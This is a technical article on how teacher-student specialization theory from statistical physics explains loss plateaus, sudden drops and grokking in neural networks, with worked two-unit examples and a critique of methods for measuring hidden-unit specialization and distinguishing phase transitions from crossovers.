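# How far teacher-student specialization theory explains abrupt changes in neural network training

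## The teacher-student model and what it predicts about sudden learning

In the statistical physics of learning, a teacher-student model consists of two neural networks. The teacher has fixed weights and labels the data, and the student starts from random weights and learns to reproduce those labels. Because the theorist chooses the teacher, they know what the student should learn, and for some simple networks a few equations describe the whole course of training. Physicists solved an important two-layer case in the 1990s. In their solution, the error barely falls for a long stretch of training, called a plateau, and then drops suddenly. The drop begins when the student's hidden units (the neurons between input and output), which had all been doing the same job, start to do different ones. Researchers call this change specialization.

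Curves of that shape are common in modern machine learning. A transformer's training loss can plateau and then fall within a short stretch of steps. Some networks fit their training data early but get unseen data right only much later, a delay called grokking. A language model may show no sign of a skill until it reaches a certain size. Specialization theory is a natural candidate to explain all three, but there are others. For example, small initial weights can hold a network near a point with almost no gradient even when its units already differ. The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation. Specialization theory can be tested on its more detailed predictions about the plateau's height and length, and about how the weights change during it.

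### The soft committee machine and its overlaps

The standard model is the soft committee machine, a two-layer network that adds the outputs of its smooth hidden units with equal, fixed weights. Training changes only the weights from the input to the hidden units. Biehl and Schwarze studied how the model learns in *Learning by online gradient descent* (1995), and Saad and Solla solved the model for any number of hidden units in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*.

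An input $\xi$ has $N$ independent components with mean zero and variance one. The student has $K$ hidden units with weight vectors $J_1,\dots,J_K$, the teacher has $M$ units with weight vectors $B_1,\dots,B_M$, and their outputs are

$$\sigma=\sum_{i=1}^{K} g(x_i),\quad x_i=J_i\cdot\xi,\qquad\qquad \zeta=\sum_{n=1}^{M} g(y_n),\quad y_n=B_n\cdot\xi .$$

The function $g(x)=\mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt2)$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The student's error on a single input is $\tfrac12(\sigma-\zeta)^2$, and the generalization error $\epsilon_g$ is its average over all inputs.

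An overlap is an inner product between two weight vectors, on a scale where teacher vectors have length one. The model has student-teacher overlaps $R_{in}=J_i\cdot B_n$, student-student overlaps $Q_{ik}=J_i\cdot J_k$ (with $Q_{ii}$ the squared length of a student vector) and teacher-teacher overlaps $T_{nm}=B_n\cdot B_m$, which never change. These numbers fix the error completely. To see why, note that an input affects the error only through the activations $x_i$ and $y_n$. Each activation is a sum of $N$ independent contributions, so over random inputs the activations follow a joint Gaussian distribution, exactly if the inputs are Gaussian and to a good approximation if they are not but $N$ is large. A Gaussian distribution with zero mean has no properties beyond its covariances, and the covariances here are the overlaps: $\langle x_iy_n\rangle=R_{in}$, $\langle x_ix_k\rangle=Q_{ik}$, $\langle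 y_ny_m\rangle=T_{nm}$. Everything else about the weights drops out of the average. For erf units the average has a closed form:

$$\epsilon_g=\frac1\pi\Big\{\sum_{i,k}\arcsin\frac{Q_{ik}}{\sqrt{1+Q_{ii}}\sqrt{1+Q_{kk}}}+\sum_{n,m}\arcsin\frac{T_{nm}}{\sqrt{1+T_{nn}}\sqrt{1+T_{mm}}}-2\sum_{i,n}\arcsin\frac{R_{in}}{\sqrt{1+Q_{ii}}\sqrt{1+T_{nn}}}\Big\}.$$

A student with 1000 inputs and two hidden units has 2000 weights, but for a given two-unit teacher, its error depends on only seven numbers: the four overlaps between student and teacher weight vectors, the squared lengths of the two student vectors, and the overlap between those two vectors.

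### From single updates to differential equations

The analysis assumes online learning, also called one-pass learning, in which every training step uses a fresh example that never comes back. With learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent changes a student vector by

$$J_i\;\to\;J_i+\frac{\eta}{N}\,\delta_i\,\xi,\qquad \delta_i=g'(x_i)\,(\zeta-\sigma).$$

Take the inner product of both sides with $B_n$, and the change in $R_{in}$ comes out as $(\eta/N)\,\delta_i y_n$. The same operation on two student vectors gives the change in $Q_{ik}$, with an additional term in $\eta^2$ because both vectors move at once. Neither expression contains an individual weight. Each step shifts an overlap by an amount of order $1/N$, and over a number of steps proportional to $N$ the random parts of these shifts average out. In the thermodynamic limit, where $N$ goes to infinity while the number of examples per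 input, $t=\mu/N$ after $\mu$ steps, stays finite, the overlaps follow deterministic equations:

$$\frac{dR_{in}}{dt}=\eta\,\langle\delta_i y_n\rangle,\qquad \frac{dQ_{ik}}{dt}=\eta\,\langle\delta_i x_k\rangle+\eta\,\langle\delta_k x_i\rangle+\eta^2\langle\delta_i\delta_k\rangle .$$

The averages on the right-hand side are again Gaussian averages over activations, so they are functions of the overlaps. The system is therefore closed, meaning that the overlaps at one moment determine the overlaps at the next. In *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla write out every average explicitly for erf units, which leaves a small set of ordinary differential equations that are easy to integrate numerically.

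This argument relies heavily on fresh data, because a new input is independent of the student's current weights, which makes the activations Gaussian. In *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets*, Coolen and Saad (2000) studied training sets whose size is proportional to $N$. The student then sees the same examples again, and the Gaussian description breaks down. The one-pass setting is still used, and *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) applies it to the question of why networks with very many parameters still generalize.

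### One trajectory with two hidden units

Saad and Solla plot the case $K=M=3$. The published formulas also cover the simpler case of two student units and two teacher units. Let the two teacher vectors be orthogonal and of length one. $R$ is the overlap between a student unit and the teacher unit it eventually copies, $S$ is its overlap with the other teacher unit, $Q$ is the squared length of a student vector, and $C$ is the overlap between the two student vectors.

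| Stage | $R$ | $S$ | $Q$ | $C$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Symmetric plateau | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.0116 |
| Early in the escape | 0.508 | 0.308 | 0.353 | 0.313 | 0.0104 |
| Specialized | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row's error comes from putting its overlaps into the formula for $\epsilon_g$. The starting squared length of 0.25 is the middle of the range Saad and Solla used. The early-escape row is an illustration in which $R$ and $S$ move by 0.1 in opposite directions and the student vectors stay in the plane of the teacher vectors.

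Training opens with a fast fall. Both student vectors turn towards the sum of the two teacher vectors, because that direction lowers the error for either unit, and they arrive near $J_1=J_2=0.408\,(B_1+B_2)$, at 45 degrees to each teacher vector. The student then computes $2g(x)$ with a single $x$. It has two hidden units and the function of one. For general $K=M$, and in the limit of a small learning rate, Saad and Solla give the overlaps at this point as $Q=C=1/(2K-1)$ and $R=S=1/\sqrt{K(2K-1)}$, and the error as

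$$\epsilon_g^*=\frac K\pi\Big\{\frac\pi6-K\arcsin\frac1{2K}\Big\}.$$

This yields 0.0203 for $K=3$, the value they print, and 0.0116 for $K=2$, which agrees with the table.

These numbers are small, which matters when comparing them with a real loss curve. A student that always outputs zero has an error of $K/6$, or 0.333 for two units. The plateau error is 3.5% of that, and even for very large $K$ the share rises only to $1-3/\pi$, about 4.5%. The share is small because an erf unit is close to linear for moderate inputs, and a sum of linear functions is itself a linear function, which a single direction can represent. So in the textbook case the student makes nearly all of its progress before the plateau, and the later drop looks dramatic mainly on a logarithmic axis. Producing a loss that stays near its starting value and then collapses would require at least a different teacher or activation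 function.

Why does the student get stuck? If two hidden units have identical weights they receive identical gradients, at this step and at every later one. The network's function also stays the same when two hidden units trade places, a property called permutation symmetry, so the gradient contains no preference as to which unit should copy which teacher. The plateau is a saddle, a point where the gradient vanishes although the error still falls in some direction, and the student leaves it only because random initial weights make the units slightly different. Write $R=R^*+r$ and $S=R^*-r$, where $R^*$ is the plateau value. Near the saddle the difference grows exponentially:

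$$r(t)=r_0\,e^{\eta t/\tau},\qquad \tau=\frac{\pi}{2K}(2K-1)^{1/2}(2K+1)^{3/2}.$$

For $K=2$ this gives $\tau\approx15.2$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the difference grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) for every 152 examples per input.

The error does not depend on $r$ at first order, so a student unit's overlaps with the two teacher units become unequal before the loss falls noticeably. In the table, these overlaps are already 0.51 and 0.31 when the error is only about a tenth below its plateau value. Someone who records overlaps during training should therefore be able to predict the drop.

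Because the initial difference grows exponentially, the plateau's length depends on its logarithm. A rough estimate of the escape time is $(\tau/\eta)\ln(R^*/r_0)$. With $r_0$ around 0.03, the typical size of a random overlap when $N=1000$, this is about $39/\eta$; with $r_0=10^{-12}$ it is about $407/\eta$, ten times longer. Saad and Solla drew their initial overlaps from between 0 and $10^{-12}$. Random vectors would have overlaps that small only with roughly $10^{24}$ inputs, so this choice accounts for much of the length of the plateaus in their plots. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, also found that the plateau length depends on the logarithm of the variance of the initial student-teacher overlaps.

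Once the difference is large, each student vector aligns with one teacher vector. $S$ and $C$ decay to zero, $R$ and $Q$ grow to one, and the error decays exponentially to zero, provided the learning rate stays below a maximum, which is about $5.4/K$ to leading order in $1/K$ by Saad and Solla's formula.

Measurements will not reproduce the plateau value exactly, because at a finite learning rate the student vectors keep a component outside the space of the teacher vectors. $Q$ then exceeds $C$ by some gap $\Delta$, and for $K=2$ the error rises by about $0.49\,\Delta$. A gap of 0.01 raises the plateau by more than 40%. A single drop occurs only when the teacher units are equally important. When Saad and Solla gave the units different strengths, the student left the plateau in a sequence of steps, starting with the most important teacher unit, so a loss curve with several drops is also compatible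 with the theory.

### A transition in time and a transition in the amount of data

The changes described so far happen over training time. The literature also uses "specialization" for a change that happens as the training set grows, and the two are easy to confuse because papers write $\alpha$ for the horizontal axis in both cases. In online learning, each example is also a time step, so the number of examples per input dimension measures time (written $t$ above). In the other analysis, physicists fix a set of $P$ examples and run a noisy training process until the statistics of the weights stop changing, a state they call thermal equilibrium. They describe the noise by a temperature $1/\beta$ and study how the final result depends on the sample ratio $\alpha=P/(NK)$, the number of examples per student weight.

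Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr worked this out in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* for $K=M$ in the limit of high temperature, with student vectors of fixed length. In that limit the student needs so many examples that the natural variable is the sample ratio times $\beta$. The thresholds below are values of this product, not numbers of examples per weight.

With two hidden units the transition is second order, meaning that the new state grows continuously out of the old one. The equilibrium student has $R=S$ up to a critical value of about 23.7. Beyond it, $R-S$ rises from zero as the square root of the distance from the critical value, and the curve of error against data has a kink but no jump. With three or more erf units the transition is first order: a specialized state appears at a distance from the unspecialized one, and the error jumps when the specialized state becomes the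 equilibrium. For $K=5$, Biehl and colleagues found that a specialized state first becomes locally stable at 44.3 and becomes the equilibrium state at 46.6, while the unspecialized state stays locally stable up to 62.8. Between 46.6 and 62.8, a student can stay in the unspecialized state although the specialized one is better, which physicists call metastability. In very wide students the specialized state becomes the equilibrium at about 69, but the unspecialized state stays locally stable up to $4\pi K$. The amount of data needed to make the unspecialized state unstable therefore grows much faster with width than the amount needed to make the specialized state the better one.

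Biehl and colleagues attribute the difference between two units and three to symmetry. With two units, relabelling the student's units exchanges $R$ and $S$, so the exchange leaves the free energy (the quantity that equilibrium minimizes) unchanged. No relabelling exchanges $R$ and $S$ when there are three or more units.

Symmetry is not the whole story, though, since the activation function matters as well. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, repeated the high-temperature calculation for rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. The transition was continuous for every $K$. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, then carried the ReLU result to all temperatures, for students with many hidden units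 but far more inputs. They used the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials for averaging over random training sets. Specialization sets in at

$$\alpha_c=\frac{2\pi}{\beta}+\frac{\pi-2}{2},$$

which approaches 0.57 examples per weight as the noise vanishes. Just past that point the error declines in proportion to $\alpha-\alpha_c$, with no jump. The calculation assumes a particular symmetric form for the solution, whose stability Afanah and Rosenow did not check, and it describes equilibrium only, so it contains no prediction about the course of training. For a reader with a sudden change to explain, the ReLU results remove a tempting shortcut: units can specialize without any discontinuity in performance.

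The transitions in time and in data have the same origin, the permutation symmetry of the hidden units, and Biehl and colleagues call the equilibrium transitions counterparts of the online plateaus. *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, by Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, links the two more directly. They trained students with 150 inputs and 10 hidden units by stochastic gradient descent on a fixed set of five examples per weight, and recorded training and test error whenever a run stalled. For small learning rates, the stalled runs fell on the curve that the equilibrium theory predicts for specialized and unspecialized states. Above a learning rate of about 2, the test error could differ markedly from the prediction.

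The experiment supports the claim that during a training plateau the network is roughly in the unspecialized equilibrium state. It does not show that the critical sample ratio also applies to training. Ahr and colleagues warn against expecting this, because the sharp threshold depends on the noise in the idealized process, which they could not match to a learning rate.

The drop over time is also not a phase transition in the strict sense of a change that becomes a singularity as the system grows, because the online equations have smooth solutions and the error has no kink at any finite $t$. The drop looks steeper in larger networks when the plot is rescaled to fit the whole run. This is because the initial overlaps shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, which lengthens the plateau with the logarithm of $N$, while the drop takes about the same $t$. The online theory is therefore the right one for plots against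 training steps, and the equilibrium theory for plots against training set size. In the equilibrium theory, a real discontinuity can occur for some activation functions but not others.

### Predictions and assumptions

Several consequences of the solved model are open to a check in an ordinary network, where nobody knows the teacher:

- Hidden units are interchangeable before the drop and distinct after it. On the plateau they all contribute the same function of the relevant input directions, though their weights can still differ in directions that have nothing to do with the target, so a raw comparison of weights may understate how alike they are. In a transformer's attention layers the units to compare are attention heads.
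- The plateau error equals the error of a narrower network. In the example above, a single hidden unit with output weight 2 does exactly as well as the two-unit student on its plateau. Richert and colleagues found, for students with at least as many units as the teacher and suitably scaled outputs, that the height of the plateau does not depend on the student's width at all. (They scale outputs by $1/\sqrt M$, which halves the error for $M=2$, to about 0.0058.)
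- The larger the initial asymmetry between the units, the shorter the plateau. Multiplying the asymmetry by ten saves a fixed amount of time, about $35/\eta$ for two units, however long the plateau was to begin with. Doubling a small learning rate halves the plateau.

The interchangeability of units is the most specific of these predictions. Plateaus with other causes may also end sooner after a change in the initial weights or the learning rate, so confirming only the last prediction is weak evidence.

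The derivation rests on five assumptions, each of which does a definite piece of work:

- The inputs are Gaussian, or at least have independent components. This reduces the error to a function of the overlaps.
- Every step uses fresh data. Reuse makes the weights depend on the very examples that the student sees next, and the equations above no longer close.
- The student has few hidden units. The number of overlaps grows with the square of the width, and the equations stay a small system only if $K$ and $M$ remain fixed while $N$ grows.
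- The student can match the target. With fewer student units than teacher units, Saad and Solla still found a plateau and an escape, but the error then settled at a value roughly proportional to the number of missing units.
- The network is infinitely large. In a finite one the overlaps fluctuate around the deterministic solution, and near a saddle, where the escape grows out of tiny differences, even small fluctuations can change the moment of the drop.

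## Measuring whether hidden units have specialized

In a teacher-student experiment, the overlaps $R_{in}$ show when the student specializes. A network that learns from text or images has no teacher, so testing the theory there requires a substitute for $R_{in}$. Some substitutes need only one set of saved weights, while others need several complete training runs, and all of them can give misleading results.

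### Overlaps within one network

The easiest substitute to compute compares the network's own units with each other. For two units of a layer with weight vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$, compute the cosine similarity $w_i\cdot w_j/(\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|)$, which is the student-student overlap $C$ rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If the theory applies, the similarity is close to one while the loss is on the plateau and falls when the loss drops. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (2019) gives a reason to trust this measure. In the two-layer students it analyses, the overlaps between student units decayed at the same time as each student unit became strongly correlated with a single teacher unit.

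Low similarity between hidden units does not by itself show that they have specialized. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, so the units of an untrained network are about as dissimilar as those of a specialized one. Under the theory, similarity rises and then falls, and detecting this pattern requires checkpoints from before and during the plateau.

A high similarity between hidden units at the end of training does not rule out specialization, because a network with more units than the task needs may finish with duplicates. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) uses "condensation" to mean that the units of a layer gather into groups with similar outputs. The number of groups usually grows during training. In one of the paper's experiments, 1000 tanh units learned the function $\tanh(x)$ from small initial weights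 and ended up pointing in just two opposite directions. Since $\tanh(-x)=-\tanh(x)$, those two directions amount to a single role, which is all that this target needs. It is therefore better to count groups than to average similarities. It is also better to compare the units' outputs than their weights, because the groups were clearer in the outputs when the paper examined a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits.

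Noise makes the overlap between student vectors an even weaker measure of specialization. In the equilibrium theory, noise spreads these vectors over many directions unrelated to the target, so they are nearly at right angles both before and after the transition. For ReLU students with a large number $K$ of hidden units, Oostwal and colleagues found a mutual overlap of order $1/K^2$ that is positive before the transition, peaks at the transition and then declines. For sigmoidal units, the overlap is negative both before the jump and in the specialized state.

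The natural way to compare attention heads is by their attention patterns. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) did this for small transformers that learn modular arithmetic. The mean similarity between heads rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time the network generalized, then fell to 0.88 while accuracy held. At face value, this order is the reverse of what specialization theory predicts, since the heads grew more alike as the network improved. But attention weights are never negative and the inputs have only three tokens, so even unrelated heads have a large positive similarity. Without knowing the similarity expected by chance, it is hard to tell whether heads with a mean similarity of 0.88 count as different.

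Another substitute is to treat the network's final weight vectors as the teacher's and compute each unit's overlap with every final vector at each checkpoint. On a symmetric plateau, a unit should overlap about equally with all of them. When it specializes, its overlap with its own final vector should become larger than its overlaps with the others. This also needs only one run, provided the checkpoints were saved.

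A unit's overlap with its own final vector reaches one by construction, even in a network that has only memorized its training data. The overlap curve can therefore show when a unit changed, but not whether it learned anything useful. Also, if training changes the initial weights only a little, each unit is close to its final vector from the first step. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) shows that this can happen. It follows neurons along the principal axes of the final weight covariance, a reference that also comes from the end of training, and finds that the neurons move as a population, with negligible motion of individual neurons relative to the rest. In such a network, a unit's closeness to its final vector mostly reflects where it started.

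### Matching units across random seeds

If the task determines which features the units learn, networks that start from different random weights should end with similar units in a different order. *Convergent Learning* (2015) examined whether permuting the units of one network can match them one-to-one with the units of another. This test requires at least two full training runs on the same task.

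In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to five independently trained copies of a small language model. They recorded the neurons' activations on 5 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the most strongly correlated neuron in another. They then subtracted the best correlation they could get after mixing the other model's neurons with a random matrix, and counted the neuron as universal if the difference was above 0.5. After 100,000 training steps 4.7% of neurons were universal, and after 300,000 steps 5.7% were. Setting the activations of the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more than doing the same to all the other neurons.

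The percentage depends heavily on the cutoff. At 300,000 steps, it was 11.3% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4% with a cutoff of 0.6. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes the broader point that apparent convergence between networks depends on the metric. A low match rate is also ambiguous because two networks can divide the same features among their units differently.

On a symmetric plateau, all units compute the same function of the relevant inputs, so a unit in one run correlates almost perfectly with every unit in the other. The best match therefore looks excellent although nothing has specialized. A random mixture of these units correlates just as well, so subtracting its correlation leaves an excess close to zero. The excess should rise when the units specialize, but three checkpoints 100,000 steps apart are too coarse to show whether it rises suddenly. A baseline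 is also needed because networks can be similar by chance. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) reports some similarity even between two untrained networks, probably because their weights come from the same distribution.

### Alignment with features known from the task

Sometimes the experimenter knows which input directions matter, because they generated the data or because the task has a known solution. These directions can then stand in for the teacher vectors. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, drew 60-dimensional inputs from 25 clusters. Each cluster $c$ has a mean $\mu_c$ and one direction $v_c$ that determines the output within that cluster. Their score for neuron $j$ is

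$$S_j=\max_c\frac{\sqrt{(w_j\cdot\mu_c)^2+(w_j\cdot v_c)^2}}{\|w_j\|},$$

the cosine of the angle between the neuron's weights and the plane of its best-fitting cluster. A neuron counts as specialized if its score is at least 0.9. A neuron that divides its weight evenly between two clusters gets 0.71 and fails. When they randomized the weight directions within the relevant subspaces, effectively no neuron passed.

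The percentage of active neurons that specialize can mislead because it depends on how many neurons are active. With ReLU units, 15.7% of the active neurons had specialized, compared with 77.7% with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. But the ReLU network had 3879 active neurons and the GELU network only 431, so the ReLU network contained about 609 specialized neurons and the GELU network about 335. A neuron whose weights align with one cluster may also respond to others. On average, the specialized GELU neurons drew only 44% of their activation energy (mean squared activation) from their own clusters.

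Searching many features for the largest overlap raises the level expected by chance, so that level should be calculated. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) treats overlaps of order $d^{-1/2}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, as the random bulk, and identifies specialization with overlaps that leave this bulk. With 1000 inputs, a typical random overlap is about 0.03, but the largest of 100 random overlaps is near 0.09. A search over 100 features therefore gives evidence of specialization only if it finds an overlap well above 0.09.

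This approach cannot find a feature that nobody thought of. A network might solve the task with combinations of the listed directions and score low throughout. The same limitation applies to attention heads in language models, where researchers use grammatical relations as the known features. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025), which measures specialization by one entropy over unit activations and another over output weights, finds that specialization profiles vary with the initialization, so one unspecialized run is weak evidence about the task.

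### Learning curves of networks of different width

Loss curves alone are enough to check the prediction that a wide network's plateau lies at the error of a narrower one. The test requires training narrower networks as well, but it doesn't require knowing the features or inspecting the weights, so it can also be used on image data.

*Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a network starts with exactly identical units, a model with fewer parameters reproduces its outputs at every training step.

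The narrow network used for comparison should have trainable output weights, and it has to reach its own best error rather than stall on a plateau. A single unit with output weight 2 matches the two-unit student's plateau error of 0.0116. If the output weight is fixed at 1, the best single unit that points along the sum of the two teacher vectors has an error of about 0.030, so the comparison wrongly appears to refute the theory. Two errors can also agree by coincidence, so a match at several widths is much better evidence than a match at one.

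### The symmetry-breaking distance

Ziyin and colleagues also propose a direct measure of whether a symmetry still holds in the weights. For any symmetry, project the parameters $\theta$ onto the set of parameters that the symmetry leaves unchanged, and take the squared distance $\Delta=\|\theta-P\theta\|^2$. When the symmetry is the exchange of two units, the projection replaces both units' weights by their average, so

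$$\Delta_{ij}=\|w_i-\bar w\|^2+\|w_j-\bar w\|^2=\tfrac12\|w_i-w_j\|^2,\qquad \bar w=\tfrac12(w_i+w_j).$$

They treat the symmetry as broken when the distance exceeds a cutoff between 0.05 and 0.2. To avoid measuring all 2016 pairs in a layer with 64 units, they sort the units by the length of their weight vectors and measure only the 63 neighbouring pairs.

In the main experiment by Ziyin and colleagues, the teacher and student networks both had five layers of 64 tanh units. The student's weights started near zero, and it trained on 300 examples for 50,000 steps. The distances began around $10^{-4}$, and the times when they crossed the cutoff closely matched the periods when the loss fell quickly. Ziyin and colleagues repeated the experiment with quadratic and sine units. In further experiments with the same kind of network, more pairs stayed within 0.1 of each other when the labels were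 noisier, the inputs weaker or the teacher simpler. In five-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, symmetry breaking dominated in the early layers, while the later layers were closer to symmetric. They used a cutoff of 1 for these networks, far above the range for the other experiments.

The method needs only checkpoints, but several details affect its reading:

- The cutoff is absolute. Two ReLU units that point the same way, one twice as long as the other, can act as a single unit, yet their distance is 0.5 if the shorter has length one.
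- In a student that starts near zero, all distances are tiny at first simply because all weights are tiny. The distances then cross the cutoff when the weights grow, and the loss falls at the same time whether or not the symmetry caused the plateau.
- Sorting by length can overcount. Take four units of nearly equal length, ordered so that they alternate between two directions. All three neighbouring pairs are far apart, although the layer has only two roles.
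- For the teacher-student plots, Ziyin and colleagues computed the ordinary distance between neighbouring units' first-layer weights. An ordinary distance of 0.1 corresponds to $\Delta=0.005$, so cutoffs do not carry over from one version to the other.

### Two units in four states

We can check these measures against each other in the two-unit student. Let the features be the orthogonal teacher vectors $B_1$ and $B_2$, and let $U$ be a unit vector in a third direction, on which the target does not depend.

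| State | Weights | Mutual overlap | Unit 1 with $B_1$, $B_2$ | Unit 2 with $B_1$, $B_2$ | $\Delta$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | both $0.408(B_1+B_2)$ | 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0 | 0.0116 |
| Early in the escape | $0.508B_1+0.308B_2$ and the reverse | 0.89 | 0.86, 0.52 | 0.52, 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.0104 |
| After the drop | $B_1$ and $B_2$ | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Different, no feature learned | $0.5(B_1+B_2)\pm0.707\,U$ | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.0232 |

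All overlaps are cosines. Early in the escape, the overlaps with the features have clearly separated, while the mutual overlap is still 0.89 and $\Delta$ is below the lowest cutoff. Of the measures in the table, the overlap with known features detects specialization earliest.

The last two rows have the same mutual overlap, the same $\Delta$ and weight vectors of the same length, so no measure that compares only the two units with each other can distinguish the rows. In the last row, the units differ only along $U$, neither prefers either feature, and the error is twice that of the plateau. Comparing their activations would not help if the inputs vary as much along $U$ as along the other directions. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, found a whole phase of this kind in a solvable model of attention heads. A smaller version of the effect occurs on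 ordinary plateaus, where a finite learning rate opens a gap $Q-C$ without any specialization. For units of equal length, $\Delta$ equals this gap.

Replacing both of a student's weight vectors with their average and measuring the error again distinguishes the two states. Averaging turns both students into the same network, with both units at $0.5(B_1+B_2)$ and an error of 0.0203. The specialized student's error rises from zero, so the difference between its units was reducing the error. The other student's error falls from 0.0232, so the difference between its units was useless or harmful. This test doesn't require a list of features, but it does require choosing the right pair of units, because averaging two duplicates in a wide specialized network doesn't change the error.

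### Phase transition or crossover

Finding that units specialize during a sharp change does not settle whether the change is a phase transition or a crossover, which stays smooth however large the system grows. In a finite network, both look like steep smooth curves. Measurements at one network size can show where a change happens, how steep it is and whether the units specialize at that point, but not whether the change would sharpen without limit as the network grows. The same curve could belong to a family of networks in which the change becomes a jump at large sizes, or to one in which it keeps its width. More seeds or a finer grid at the same size do not resolve this. Catteau and colleagues note of their own experiments that finite-dimensional runs cannot by themselves establish the singularity that defines a transition.

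Physicists deal with this by finite-size scaling, which compares systems of several sizes. The experimenter chooses a measure of size $L$, a control parameter $f$ (such as the fraction of the data used for training) and an observable $m$ that differs between the two states.

First, locate the transition at each size. One common tool is the Binder cumulant,

$$U_4=1-\frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

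where the average runs over repeated runs. At a critical point the shape of the distribution of $m$ does not depend on size, so the curves of $U_4$ against $f$ for different sizes should cross at one value $f_c$.

The next check is whether the change gets narrower as the size increases. If the rise from low to high $m$ spans 0.20 in $f$ at size 50, 0.10 at size 100 and 0.05 at size 200, it is approaching a jump or a kink. If the widths at sizes 100 and 200 are instead 0.16 and 0.15, it is probably a crossover. The variation between runs gives a related test, because its peak grows as a power of $L$ near a transition but levels off in a crossover.

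The most demanding check is data collapse. Near a continuous transition the curves should obey

$$m(f,L)=L^{-\beta/\nu}\,F\big[(f-f_c)L^{1/\nu}\big],$$

with the same exponents $\beta$ and $\nu$ and the same function $F$ for every size. Plotting $L^{\beta/\nu}m$ against $(f-f_c)L^{1/\nu}$ should then put all the curves on top of one another.

The distribution of $m$ across runs depends on the order of the transition. It develops two peaks at a first-order transition, because the two states coexist and some runs end in each, but keeps a single peak at a continuous transition.

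The same comparison of sizes tests the infinite-size assumption behind the online theory. Because the plateau lengthens with the logarithm of $N$, each fourfold increase in $N$ should add about $10.5/\eta$ examples per input to the two-unit student's plateau. The loss curves for different sizes should coincide after a shift by that amount. If the length of the drop, measured in examples per input, changes with $N$, the online equations do not describe the network.

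The choice of time axis can make a transition look sharper than it is. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) aligns runs by the epoch $g$ at which each network groks and plots them against $(\text{epoch}-g)/g$, because grokking times span orders of magnitude across sizes. This axis is sensible for separating the periods before and after the change, but it would be misleading as a test of sharpness. If a rise takes 100 epochs at every size while $g$ grows from 1000 to 10,000, its width on this axis shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 even though the rise has not sharpened.

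### A worked case: grokking in modular addition

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, carried out most of this program on a standard grokking task, in which a small transformer receives two numbers and must output their sum modulo a prime $p$. The transformer had two layers, four attention heads and a width of 128, and only its number of possible tokens varied. The size was $p$, and the control parameter was the fraction $f$ of the $p^2$ possible sums used for training. A broad sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251, and a follow-up near the transition covered six primes from 149 to 397. Each combination of $p$ and $f$ had 50 seeds.

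The observable describes the network's internal representations instead of its accuracy. Bi and colleagues fed held-out inputs to the trained network, computed the covariance matrix of the hidden activations, and took the logarithm of the ratio of the variance in the five directions of largest variance to the variance in the rest. The value is high when a few directions dominate. They averaged it over the last 40 logged checkpoints of each run.

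| Check | Broad sweep | Near the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing point $f_c$ | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Preference for growth over saturation ($\Delta$AIC) | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Minimum of $U_4$, extrapolated to infinite $p$ | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The rise in the observable became visibly steeper with $p$, and the Binder curves crossed near a common training fraction. Bi and colleagues fitted the peak variation between seeds with a power law and with a curve that levels off, then compared the two using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores a fit by its error and its number of parameters. Both have two parameters, and the power law had the better score on both grids. The strongly negative minimum of $U_4$ at the largest sizes points to a first-order transition, but the distribution over seeds had a single peak. Data collapse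 failed as a test because one version gave suspiciously good fits and estimates of $1/\nu$ ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which sizes were included. They conclude that the data support a transition and strongly disfavor a smooth crossover, but leave the order of the transition unresolved.

The study's main merit is that its test could have failed. Bi and colleagues list the outcomes that would have counted against a transition: curves that do not sharpen, crossings that drift with size, variation that saturates, or a common crossing that disappears on the finer grid. The evidence is still weaker than "strongly disfavor" suggests. The sizes span only a factor of 7.5. If each prime contributes one point to the fit, the AIC difference in the broad sweep means that the saturating curve had about 2.4 times the squared error of the power law. Near the transition the ratio is about 16, but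 from only six points. The saturating formula is also just one of many possible crossovers. The estimate of $f_c$ moved by 0.028 between the grids, more than the spread on the finer one, after a selection step that kept only the dominant group of crossings.

The study also takes its observable from the end of each run, so any transition it establishes is in the amount of training data, not in training time. The observable cannot replace $R_{in}$, because a few dominant directions can appear in the activations whether the hidden units share a role or have different ones.

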